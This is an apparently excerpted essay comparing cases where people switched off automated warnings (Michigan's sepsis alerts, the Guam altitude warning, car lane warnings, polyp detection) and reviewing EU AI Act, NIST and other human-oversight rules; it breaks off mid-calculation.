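The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple learned model that adds up weighted measurements. Epic fitted the weights to records from three healthcare organisations, which did not include the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The Michigan hospital chose to trigger an alert at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's recommended threshold range of 5 to 8.

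The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). To check the nurses' reports, the researchers counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

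| Week beginning, in days from the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A nurse with five patients throughout would have gone from about one alert every two days to one every day.

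Judging by these figures, a hospital could also have noticed the change sooner. In the week that began 14 days after the first case, the number of alerts was only 9% above its earlier level, which is easy to overlook, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen by about 60%. A monitor that divided alerts by patients would therefore have given a clear signal about a week before one that only counted alerts.

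### A failing model or sicker patients

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame the model for the alerts, which they call spurious and attribute to dataset shift (also called distribution shift). They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the hospital's committee on clinical AI took the model out of use for that reason. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, chaired the committee.

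Wong and colleagues, including Singh, were more cautious four months later. They treated dataset shift as one of two possible causes. The other was that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to trigger a correct alert. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

The cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise. If none of the roughly 3,500 patients no longer in the hospitals would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%. Sending healthier patients home cannot increase the number of alerts, so the additional 410 a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores in the same kinds of patient. New patients with severe Covid-19 may have been at high risk of sepsis,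 in which case the model was right about them, or they may only have resembled people with bacterial sepsis.

An accurate alert could also fail to help. Hospitals built many of their responses to sepsis around bacterial infection, and Wong and colleagues point out that these may not suit patients with Covid-19. A nurse who follows the usual procedure after a correct alert could then be doing work that does little for the patient.

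To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the share of alerts that preceded confirmed sepsis before and during the pandemic. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the claim that a shift made the model unreliable rests mainly on the judgement of people close to the decision. Their judgement deserves some weight because they knew the hospital and its patients.

The committee could reasonably act without settling the question, because what mattered was whether staff would do better with or without the alerts. Nurses in the first wave had little time. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts, and that the nurses found the number untenable.

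### How well the model had worked before

The model had already performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Yet it gave alerts for 18% of all stays. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients with alerts to find one case, according to Singh in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers defined sepsis by official US criteria, whereas Epic had relied on treatment records, which may partly explain why their results differed from the hospital's earlier expectations.

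Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model identified patients before doctors did, which bears more directly on the value of the switch. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020 and measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered relevant tests or treatment.

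The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests that much of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' orders, which raised the scores of patients doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Before any such order, a patient with an alert had a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% chance for all patients, and the model flagged only 20% of sepsis cases. In 85% of cases, staff ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

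These results make it likely that the pause did little harm to Michigan's patients. Suppose a hospital considers one missed case as bad as 50 false alerts, like the hypothetical ward. With 19 false alerts for every real case, the early alerts were worth having only if staff would otherwise have missed more than 38% of the real cases flagged. Staff usually acted before the criteria were met, so they would probably have missed fewer than that. But the figures cover the whole period from 2018 to 2020, and staff under pressure in April 2020 may have been slower than usual.

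Other hospitals may lose more by turning the alerts off. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of why the model's performance varies between hospitals, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative reports that a trial at MetroHealth, another US hospital system, went well enough to end early, and that the hospital then turned the alerts on for all emergency patients. Epic has an interest in that result, and its representative largely credits how the hospital's teams responded to the alerts.

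Neither Wong and colleagues nor Kamran and colleagues compared patients' outcomes before and after the pause, so its effect on patients remains unknown. Such a comparison would mean little anyway, because the pandemic changed the patients, the treatments and the staff's workload at the same time. Pausing the alerts in only some wards would have allowed a better comparison, but a hospital in an emergency has other priorities.

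The model's return is also poorly documented. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues call the change a pause. Kamran and colleagues had scores for patients up to December 2020, so the model apparently kept scoring patients, effectively in shadow mode. When the 24-hospital study came out in November 2021, Singh described the alert threshold at Michigan in the present tense, which suggests that the alerts were back. Neither he nor the researchers explain what evidence the hospital required before restoring them.

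### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, crashed into high ground about 3 miles from the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), explains why a warning that covered the high ground was off.

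The minimum safe altitude warning program gives air traffic controllers a visual and audible alert when an aircraft is below a set altitude or soon will be, so they can warn the pilots. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it had no training data that could differ from the conditions in which it was used. Its settings could still be unsuitable, and controllers on Guam believed it was giving numerous false alerts.

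The system had covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. The solution was a set of new settings, prepared in March 1993, that suppressed all alerts within 54 miles. This left only a ring one mile wide, which made up less than 4% of the original area and was nowhere near the airport. The people who relied on the software had disabled it where it mattered while leaving it running.

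The Guam facility of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, submitted the change. The FAA's regional office approved it, and its Technical Center in New Jersey modified the software. The change took effect in February 1995. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the staff reportedly intended it to be temporary, until they found a better way to reduce the nuisance alerts. No document records the agreement, and the FAA could not later explain its specific reasons.

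### What remained in place of the warning

The FAA did not replace the suppressed alerts and relied on existing protections, chiefly the controller's attention. The controller who had guided flight 801 was still responsible for watching it after he told the crew to contact the airport tower. The terminal radar display immediately to his right would have shown the aircraft descending too early, but he was not monitoring the display. He told investigators that other duties had occupied him, yet the recordings show no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until 83 seconds after it. The tower could not easily make up for this because it had no working radar display.

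A different altitude warning, on the display for aircraft en route, was still working. It used a single minimum altitude for the approach and gave only a visual alert, about 6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) notes that the aircraft's own ground-warning system announced "minimums" about 12 seconds before impact, and that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb then. The captain started to abandon the landing about 4 seconds before impact.

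After the accident, investigators and FAA staff ran a simulation with the suppressed warning's original settings. It produced an alert about 64 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was at 1,700 feet. The NTSB concluded that this would have left enough time for the controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the hill.

That conclusion is plausible, but a warning would have given the crew only a chance to avoid the accident. The message had to pass through two controllers, and a crew that did not respond promptly to cockpit warnings might also have been slow to respond to one by radio. Controllers accustomed to false alerts might have ignored a real one. After the FAA restored the system with better settings, it still gave about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, the two and a half years of suppression would have spared controllers about 16,000 of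 them, and the original settings presumably produced more.

The NTSB therefore concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the rest of the flight crew's failure to check him. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's suppression of the warning and poor management of the system as contributing factors.

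### Why the warning stayed off

The temporary measure lasted two and a half years, partly because nobody had set an end date. The FAA had several chances to reconsider. In July 1995 its inspectors noted that the warning was inhibited, but they had no established policy on this and recorded it as an item for information, which required no follow-up. Their report also mentioned a notice to pilots, which investigators could not find. A new digital terrain map, due in April 1995, had been delayed until August.

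New software that went into use in April 1996 kept the same area suppressed, and no one had to make the decision again. A second inspection of the facility a year later did not mention the suppression. Nothing in controllers' daily work drew attention to the missing warning, because they would also have seen no low-altitude alerts if every aircraft had been at a safe height.

The FAA restored the warning on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, by adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. Recalibrating a learned component is a similar middle course between leaving it unchanged and disabling it. Because the fix took so little time, the FAA might have been able to make it years earlier, although after a fatal accident an agency can find staff and money that it could not find before.

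The system also had gaps at sites other than Guam. The FAA rechecked all 193 sites with the warning and found that Fayetteville, North Carolina, lacked the right settings for its new radar. During test flights at 23 sites, it discovered a previously unknown suppressed area at Florence, South Carolina. Inspectors had not been required to test the warning when they approved a new radar, so the FAA added such tests and central oversight of software changes.

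Even then, officials could be wrong about whether a warning worked. In September 1999 an FAA representative stated that Guam's tower was receiving audible alerts. Two weeks later it emerged that the tower had the equipment but received no alerts, because the other facility did not transfer the necessary data when it handed over an aircraft. The FAA corrected this in October. Staff had checked that the equipment was present, but only an end-to-end test would have shown whether controllers could hear an alert.

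### Drivers and lane warnings

A car's lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car starts to leave its lane without a turn signal. Lane departure prevention steers or brakes lightly to keep the car in the lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has repeatedly checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. This method doesn't rely on drivers' memories or on what they think they ought to say.

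The first survey, of Hondas, found the lane warning on in only a third of the cars and the forward collision warning on in all but one. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports the next survey, of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. Lane systems were on in 51% of them, and other crash-avoidance systems in at least 90%. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that by 2023 lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles.

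The rise from 51% to 87% overstates the change in drivers' behaviour because Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers mostly keep lane systems on, each supplied about a third of the vehicles in the 2024 report. The share of vehicles with these systems on ranged from 56% to 99% by manufacturer. However, use of lane departure prevention rose within each of Ford, Honda and Volvo, and it was already close to 100% for Mazda.

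The comparison with collision warnings also needs care, because many newer cars either prevent the driver from disabling these systems or turn them back on at the next start. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that collision warning or automatic braking was on in 96% of vehicles, up from 93% in the nine-manufacturer survey, but Cox and colleagues could record a lasting choice in only 293 vehicles. Some drivers may have switched the system off for practical reasons. Ford lets owners of the F-150 pickup turn it off in case they attach equipment such as a snowplough to the front, and 14% of the F-150s had it off.

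### Annoyance, steering support and menus

Annoyance helps explain why drivers accepted collision warnings long before they accepted lane warnings. Lane warnings sound often in ordinary driving, especially when drivers change lanes without signalling. IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017) describes a trial with teenage drivers in which 73% of about 10,000 warnings concerned lane drifts and 8% concerned a possible forward collision. A driver who changes lanes on purpose without signalling will probably regard the warning as false, even though the system has correctly detected the departure.

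Such warnings may still be useful. Lane departures without a signal fell by more than a third while the teenagers received the warnings. A driver who turns the warning off because it keeps sounding during unsignalled lane changes may therefore lose a benefit they do not recognise.

How a car warns its driver also affects whether the driver leaves the system on. In the nine-manufacturer survey, drivers left on systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel slightly more often than systems that beeped, at 54% compared with 46%. Cox and colleagues found that drivers switched systems off most often in cars from Hyundai and Kia, the two manufacturers that still relied mainly on sound. They also cite a field study in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one.

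Steering support seems to have had a larger effect. Cox and colleagues found that systems with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to be on than those that only warned, after adjusting for the manufacturer, the vehicle's age and mileage, and some driver characteristics. However, only 22 vehicles had a warning alone, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In vehicles with prevention, 76% of drivers used it and 11% had chosen only the warning. Earlier research they cite also found that drivers more often kept systems on if they steered sooner and prevented more drifts, so better performance probably explains part of the higher use.

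Manufacturers have also made these systems harder to turn off. In the 2017 survey most vehicles had a button, but the Volvo XC90 required several steps through a menu, and 86% of its drivers left the lane system on. By 2023 just over half the vehicles used a menu. Lane systems in these vehicles were 15% more likely to be on than in vehicles with a button, after the same adjustments. Nobody assigned drivers to cars at random, so other differences between the designs could explain some of this gap.

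A menu discourages people from switching off a useful system out of irritation, but it also delays a driver who has a good reason. As a compromise, some Mazdas have a button that turns off several assistance systems for the current trip. The systems return to their menu settings the next time the car starts. All 254 of these vehicles in the survey had the lane system on in the menu. The surveyors recorded only that setting, so they would still count drivers who pressed the button on every trip as users.

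Cox and colleagues also examined speed warnings. Mazda appears to deliver its system with the warnings off and only the speed limit displayed. In 77% of the Mazdas with this system, drivers had the display on but no warning, and only 2% had turned on the audible warning. Drivers of other makes used speed warnings much more often. Like participants in the laboratory, many Mazda drivers may have kept the setting they were given rather than chosen it.

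Cox and colleagues do not say which systems use learned perception. A program that compares a car's speed with a stored map of speed limits does not need it, but one that reads speed signs through a camera often uses a classifier, and either learned or hand-written software can detect painted lane lines. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how people respond to frequent warnings than of how they respond to the particular weaknesses of learned components.

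### The safety cost of switching off a lane warning

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports of crashes between 2009 and 2015 to estimate the benefit of lane warnings. She compared vehicles with and without the warning and allowed for differences between their drivers. The warning reduced single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11%, and those with injuries by 21%. Earlier studies had found larger reductions, of nearly half for trucks in US fleets and 53% for injury crashes of Volvo cars in Sweden.

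Many of the American drivers probably had the warning off. If it helps only when it is on, and if those who switch it off would have benefited as much as the others, its effect when in use is

e = r / s

where r is the reduction for all vehicles that have the warning and s is the share of drivers who keep it on. With s = 51%, the 11% and 21% become about 22% and 41%. With s = 33%, they become 33% and 63%. This agrees with Cicchino's estimate that constant use would have brought the results into line with the earlier studies.

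The highest of these figures is probably too high. IIHS researchers found that 34% of drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated, such as by sleep or illness. A warning alone can do little for a driver who cannot respond, so it is unlikely to prevent many more than two thirds of such crashes. On the more cautious assumption, the warning reduces the relevant crashes by about a fifth, and a driver who switches it off loses that benefit. If 87% of drivers kept the same warning on instead of 51%, the reduction across all equipped vehicles would rise from 11% to about 19%.

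The benefit may differ between the two groups of drivers. People who often drift may find the warning most annoying and also need it most. Others may switch it off because they rarely drift and nearly all their warnings are unhelpful. The surveys did not link each driver's setting to later crashes, so they cannot show which kind of driver is more common.

### Doctors who could turn polyp detection on or off

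A doctor who can turn a polyp-marking program on or off during a colonoscopy is in much the same position as the workboat's skipper. The doctor can fall back on their own search and can decide anew for each patient. *Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy* (Nehme, Coronel and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a large US referral hospital left this decision to its doctors, they used the program in about half of examinations.

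Doctors found an average of 1.08 adenomas per examination after the program became available and 1.04 before, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result was similar for screening and follow-up examinations alone with the program on, at 1.27 compared with 1.17. Leaving the program off therefore does not seem to have made doctors miss many more adenomas. But the comparison used earlier patients, and the results do not rule out a modest benefit.

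Surveys of doctors and other staff give the main reasons for reluctance. Of those who answered, 82.4% were concerned about the number of false signals, 58.8% found the program very distracting, and 47.1% thought it lengthened examinations. These percentages are consistent with as few as 17 respondents. The recorded times did not support the last complaint, since the typical examination length did not change significantly. However, those times include examinations with the program off, so they could hide a small delay when it was on.

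Doctors' confidence in the program also fell as they used it. In *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress*, a review of the study, Rex reports that before the program arrived, 62.5% of the doctors who responded expected it to improve their detection rate. Afterwards, only 23.5% still believed this. Their revised opinion was fairly accurate, since detection had not measurably improved.

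The doctors may have chosen less well when to use the program. Rex notes that doctors with high detection rates turned it on more often than those with low rates. If the program mainly helps people who overlook more, the doctors who would have benefited most used it less. Weaker performers in the route-planning experiment did not seek more help either. Careful doctors may be more willing to accept any extra check, while less careful ones may not know what they are missing.

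Some evidence supports leaving the program off when a doctor already finds most adenomas. An abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports a trial with 1,373 participants, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.7% of examinations with the program and 53.9% without it. But a doctor who judged the program only by adenomas would have overlooked its main benefit, which was to raise the detection rate of sessile serrated lesions (flat growths that can also lead to cancer) from 6.0% to 9.0%. This gain did not appear among doctors who had performed at least 10,000 colonoscopies.

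Doctors can also turn off the part that bothers them and keep the rest. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* surveyed 22 participants in another trial. Between 40% and 43% found the boxes on the screen or the sounds bothersome, and 57% had turned off the sound, but 72% wanted the program available for every colonoscopy. As with the cars, people objected more to the program's interruptions than to its help.

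The person doing the examination does not always decide when the program is on. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US doctors training in gastroenterology, asked whether supervisors let them decide when to turn a program on. Of the 57 who answered, 18 said always and 12 said never. A trainee who is never allowed to decide gets no practice in judging when the program helps, although a supervisor may have good reason to make beginners search without it.

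### Trigger, fallback, authority and return

Organisations are more likely to publish an account of a suspension that ended in a disaster or took place in a research hospital than of one that passed without incident. These cases therefore cannot show how often switching off a component does harm, but readers can compare how people made and reversed each decision.

| Case | Trigger | Fallback | Who decided | Return to service |
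|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in Michigan | Nurses' reports of too many alerts | Clinical judgement without alerts | A hospital committee | No published date or test |
| Altitude warning at Guam | Nuisance alerts | Controllers watching radar, a later visual alert, and warnings in the cockpit | The local facility, with approval from the regional office | 17 days after the crash |
| Lane warnings in cars | Annoyance, especially from sounds | The driver's own attention | The driver | Whenever the driver changes the setting |
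| Polyp detection | False signals and distraction | The doctor's own search | The doctor, or a trainee's supervisor | A new choice at each examination |

In all four cases, people reacted to alerts they received, not to dangers the component missed. The Michigan model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic, but the number of alerts led to the pause. Staff complaints have the same bias, so an organisation that waits for them will tend to switch off components that alert too often and keep those that miss too much.

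The fallbacks differed most in whether someone was already doing the same work as the system. Michigan's staff usually ordered tests or treatment before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and a doctor searches the bowel whether or not the program is on. At Guam, the main fallback on the ground was the controller's close attention, but the warning existed for moments when that attention lapsed.

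Authority also determined who bore the consequences. A driver who silences a lane warning is spared the alerts and takes much of the risk, although passengers and other road users share it. The controllers at Guam were spared nuisance alerts, while the risk fell on people in aircraft whose pilots apparently had not been told of the change. Nurses in Michigan had to persuade a committee that could also consider the patients' interests. A committee that must record its reasons and review them is more likely to notice when the relief does not justify the risk. Approval by someone else is not enough by itself, since the FAA's regional office approved the change at Guam.

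The suspension at Guam lasted the longest, and it required no further decision because new versions of the software kept the setting. By contrast, the effect of Mazda's button lasts for one trip, and a doctor chooses again for the next patient. If each new version at Guam had started with the warning on, the suppression would have ended in April 1996, sixteen months before the crash, unless someone at the FAA had asked for it again and given a reason.

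## What law and standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first covers systems used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and remote biometric identification. The second covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in its Annex I, if those laws require an outside assessment of the product. A hospital's infection classifier would probably fall into the second group as medical software.

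The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the wording of Article 14 but changed its dates and the definition of a safety component.

### The power to disregard and the power to stop

Paragraph 4(d), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A nurse who judges an alert to be wrong and does not act on it is using this power, even though the classifier keeps running.

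Under paragraph 4(e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Suppose an insulin pump doses a patient automatically. A doctor can reject the next proposed dose under 4(d), but if the pump is already delivering too much insulin, somebody has to stop it. Stopping it may not be enough, because a patient who then gets no insulin is also in danger.

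Both powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue that a program that only gives advice needs no stop procedure because people can ignore it. That argument is weak when applied to hospital alerts, which keep interrupting staff who no longer believe them.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

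Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore still buy a classifier without Article 14 controls in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

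Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems that only provide convenience or optimise performance do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A learned speed controller sold as a way to save fuel would still be a safety component if a fault in it could cause a collision.

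### Duties of providers and deployers

*Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build a switch into the system and leave the deployer, such as a hospital, to decide who can use it at night.

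The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who recognises a failing classifier but has to wait for the IT department to turn it off has the competence but not the authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is slightly too short for the hypothetical ward, which needed about 200 days to check whether its classifier's miss rate had returned to normal.

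The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The stricter requirement for people assigned to oversight remains.

Article 26 also requires deployers to stop using a system in some circumstances. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Under EU product-safety law, a risk counts only if it exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. This leaves the deployer some room to consider whether the fallback would be worse, but Article 26 does not explicitly require that comparison. On a short-staffed night, the ward's patients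 were safer with a degraded classifier than with none, so suspending it immediately could increase the harm. The article also sets no test for resuming use.

### Whether a switch for one component is enough

The answer depends partly on what the provider sells as the AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A classifier can meet this definition by itself, and the Act expressly covers AI systems that are components of products. If the ward's classifier is the AI system, turning it off means not using the system, which satisfies 4(d) as long as the person on duty can do it when needed.

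Suppose a company sells a locomotive's obstacle detector, sign classifier and speed controller together as one AI system. A switch for the obstacle detector lets the driver disregard its output but not the outputs of the other two components. To satisfy 4(d), the company would also need to give the driver a way to reject those outputs.

Paragraph 4(e) is harder to satisfy. It lists intervening and interrupting as alternatives, and turning off a component is a way to intervene. On a stricter reading, both must bring the system to a safe state. A switch that leaves a locomotive moving at full speed with no obstacle detection would then fail, while one that starts a working conventional detector or applies the brakes would be more likely to comply. Under either reading, the safest course for a locomotive's designer is to provide both a component switch and a full stop. An aircraft cannot stop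 in flight, so a component switch with a tested fallback may be the only way to achieve the paragraph's purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems. A draft European standard, published in Germany by the standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on moving to a safe state. If the final version keeps this division, a provider whose system has a single switch will probably have to explain how that switch serves each function. According to DIN, the public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

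### Sector rules

The Act does not apply in the same way to every product. For some sectors, EU legislators put the oversight requirements into the sector's own rules.

| Sector | How the oversight requirements take effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas and electricity supply | Article 14 applies directly to high-risk safety components | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Article 14 applies directly to high-risk systems, but the Commission may limit it where medical-device law protects people at least as well | 2 August 2028 |
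| Machinery, including industrial robots | The Commission must add requirements that reflect those of the Act to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts relevant aviation rules | No deadline |
| Cars, trains and marine equipment | Later sector rules are to include corresponding requirements | No deadline |

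The machinery rules must reflect the Act's requirements, but aviation rules only have to take them into account, so aviation regulators have more freedom to choose a different form of control. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit for which medical devices.

None of these provisions mentions a separate switch for the learned part of a product. The UN vehicle rules give drivers the right to turn off driver assistance at any time, but this right applies to the assistance system as a whole. A manufacturer can comply without letting the driver turn off only the camera's classifier.

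### American frameworks

In 2023, the US standards agency NIST published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its practical approaches to safety include the ability to shut down, modify, or have a person intervene in systems that depart from their intended or expected function. One provision, MANAGE 2.4, calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

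The commentary in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* explains superseding as bypassing. On the locomotive, this could mean that the conventional detector's output replaces the classifier's. Disengaging could mean that the classifier loses its authority over the brakes, and deactivating could mean that it stops running. A component switch can do all of these, but again, whether it meets the provision depends on what the organisation counts as the system. The commentary also notes that performance inconsistent with intended use does not always increase risk, so such performance should prompt a comparison with the fallback before anyone switches the system off.

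Under another provision, organisations should phase out AI systems in a way that does not increase risk. It covers permanent removal, but the same condition would be useful for temporary removal. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and leaves evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. The agency is revising version 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will guide operators of critical infrastructure towards particular practices.

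The US Defense Department adopted a similar principle, "governable", in 2020 as one of its five ethical principles for AI. It calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle covers the department's own AI, so it places no duty on a hospital or railway. Its trigger, unintended behaviour, also differs from NIST's and may not cover a classifier that works as specified in fog.

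### Why a stop button does not prove effective oversight

An auditor can easily confirm that a system has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives this as an example of a checklist item, along with whether the overseer is adequately trained and knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. Such a checklist is easy to apply, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers never notice a failure. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

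Langer and colleagues describe an empirical alternative. Overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected wrong or problematic outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad decisions. Researchers could also compare displays, training methods or working conditions to find out which help most. For a component switch, the test should also record how long people take to use it. It should also record how often they turn off a component that is working well, because otherwise an overseer who switched everything off at once would get a perfect score.

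The main objection to testing overseers is the time it takes. If an overseer catches every one of 29 independent failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the overseer misses fewer than 10% of failures like these. Putting all 29 failures in one afternoon would make the test too easy, because people watch more carefully when they expect trouble. With one failure in each eight-hour session, the test takes 232 hours. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

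They suggest combining the methods, for example by using an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can justify its choice afterwards as the best available. The draft European standard may help, because it includes clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for over-reliance, and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in draft.

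### Practical instructions from Spain

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), turns Article 14 into tasks for providers and deployers. The agency planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. The guide calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan for restoring the work that the system supported. The provider documents how to interrupt the system, and the deployer documents how much autonomy the system has and the related procedures.

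The guide's most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test the people who oversee it. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies this mode and the deployer uses it for training and for tests before release. AESIA restricts it to test environments, because a deliberate error in real use could harm someone.

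This exercise is close to the empirical test Langer and colleagues describe, but it concerns single outputs. Correcting one dose does not show when a doctor would stop using the system altogether. A hospital could extend the exercise with a series of errors from the same cause, such as a faulty sensor, and record when the doctor deactivates the system and whether the continuity plan works. The guide recommends that a person approve each action in most high-risk uses. This suits a doctor who approves doses one at a time, but it would not work for a locomotive's obstacle detector, which produces several outputs a second.

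### The argument behind the law

These rules rest on the unstated assumption that a person with a control, the right training and enough information will use the control when needed, and that this will reduce harm. This depends first on the control working, and showing that it works requires an end-to-end test under realistic conditions, including a broken connection. Two years after the 1997 crash at Guam, for example, the tower there had equipment for audible alerts but still received none.

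The second premise, that training makes people competent overseers, needs evidence of how they perform after training, and attendance records are not enough. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, points out in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that judges have extensive legal training, but there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice. The third premise is that the information reaches people in time and lets them tell a failing component from a working one. Evidence for this would be detection rates and response times, measured when failures are as rare as they are in normal operation.

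The argument also needs a premise about the fallback, which has to do better than the component under the same conditions. Suppose the control works in 99% of failures, the operator notices 60% of them in time and then decides correctly in 90% of cases, and the fallback prevents harm 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, oversight prevents harm in

0.99 · 0.60 · 0.90 · 0.80 ≈ 43%

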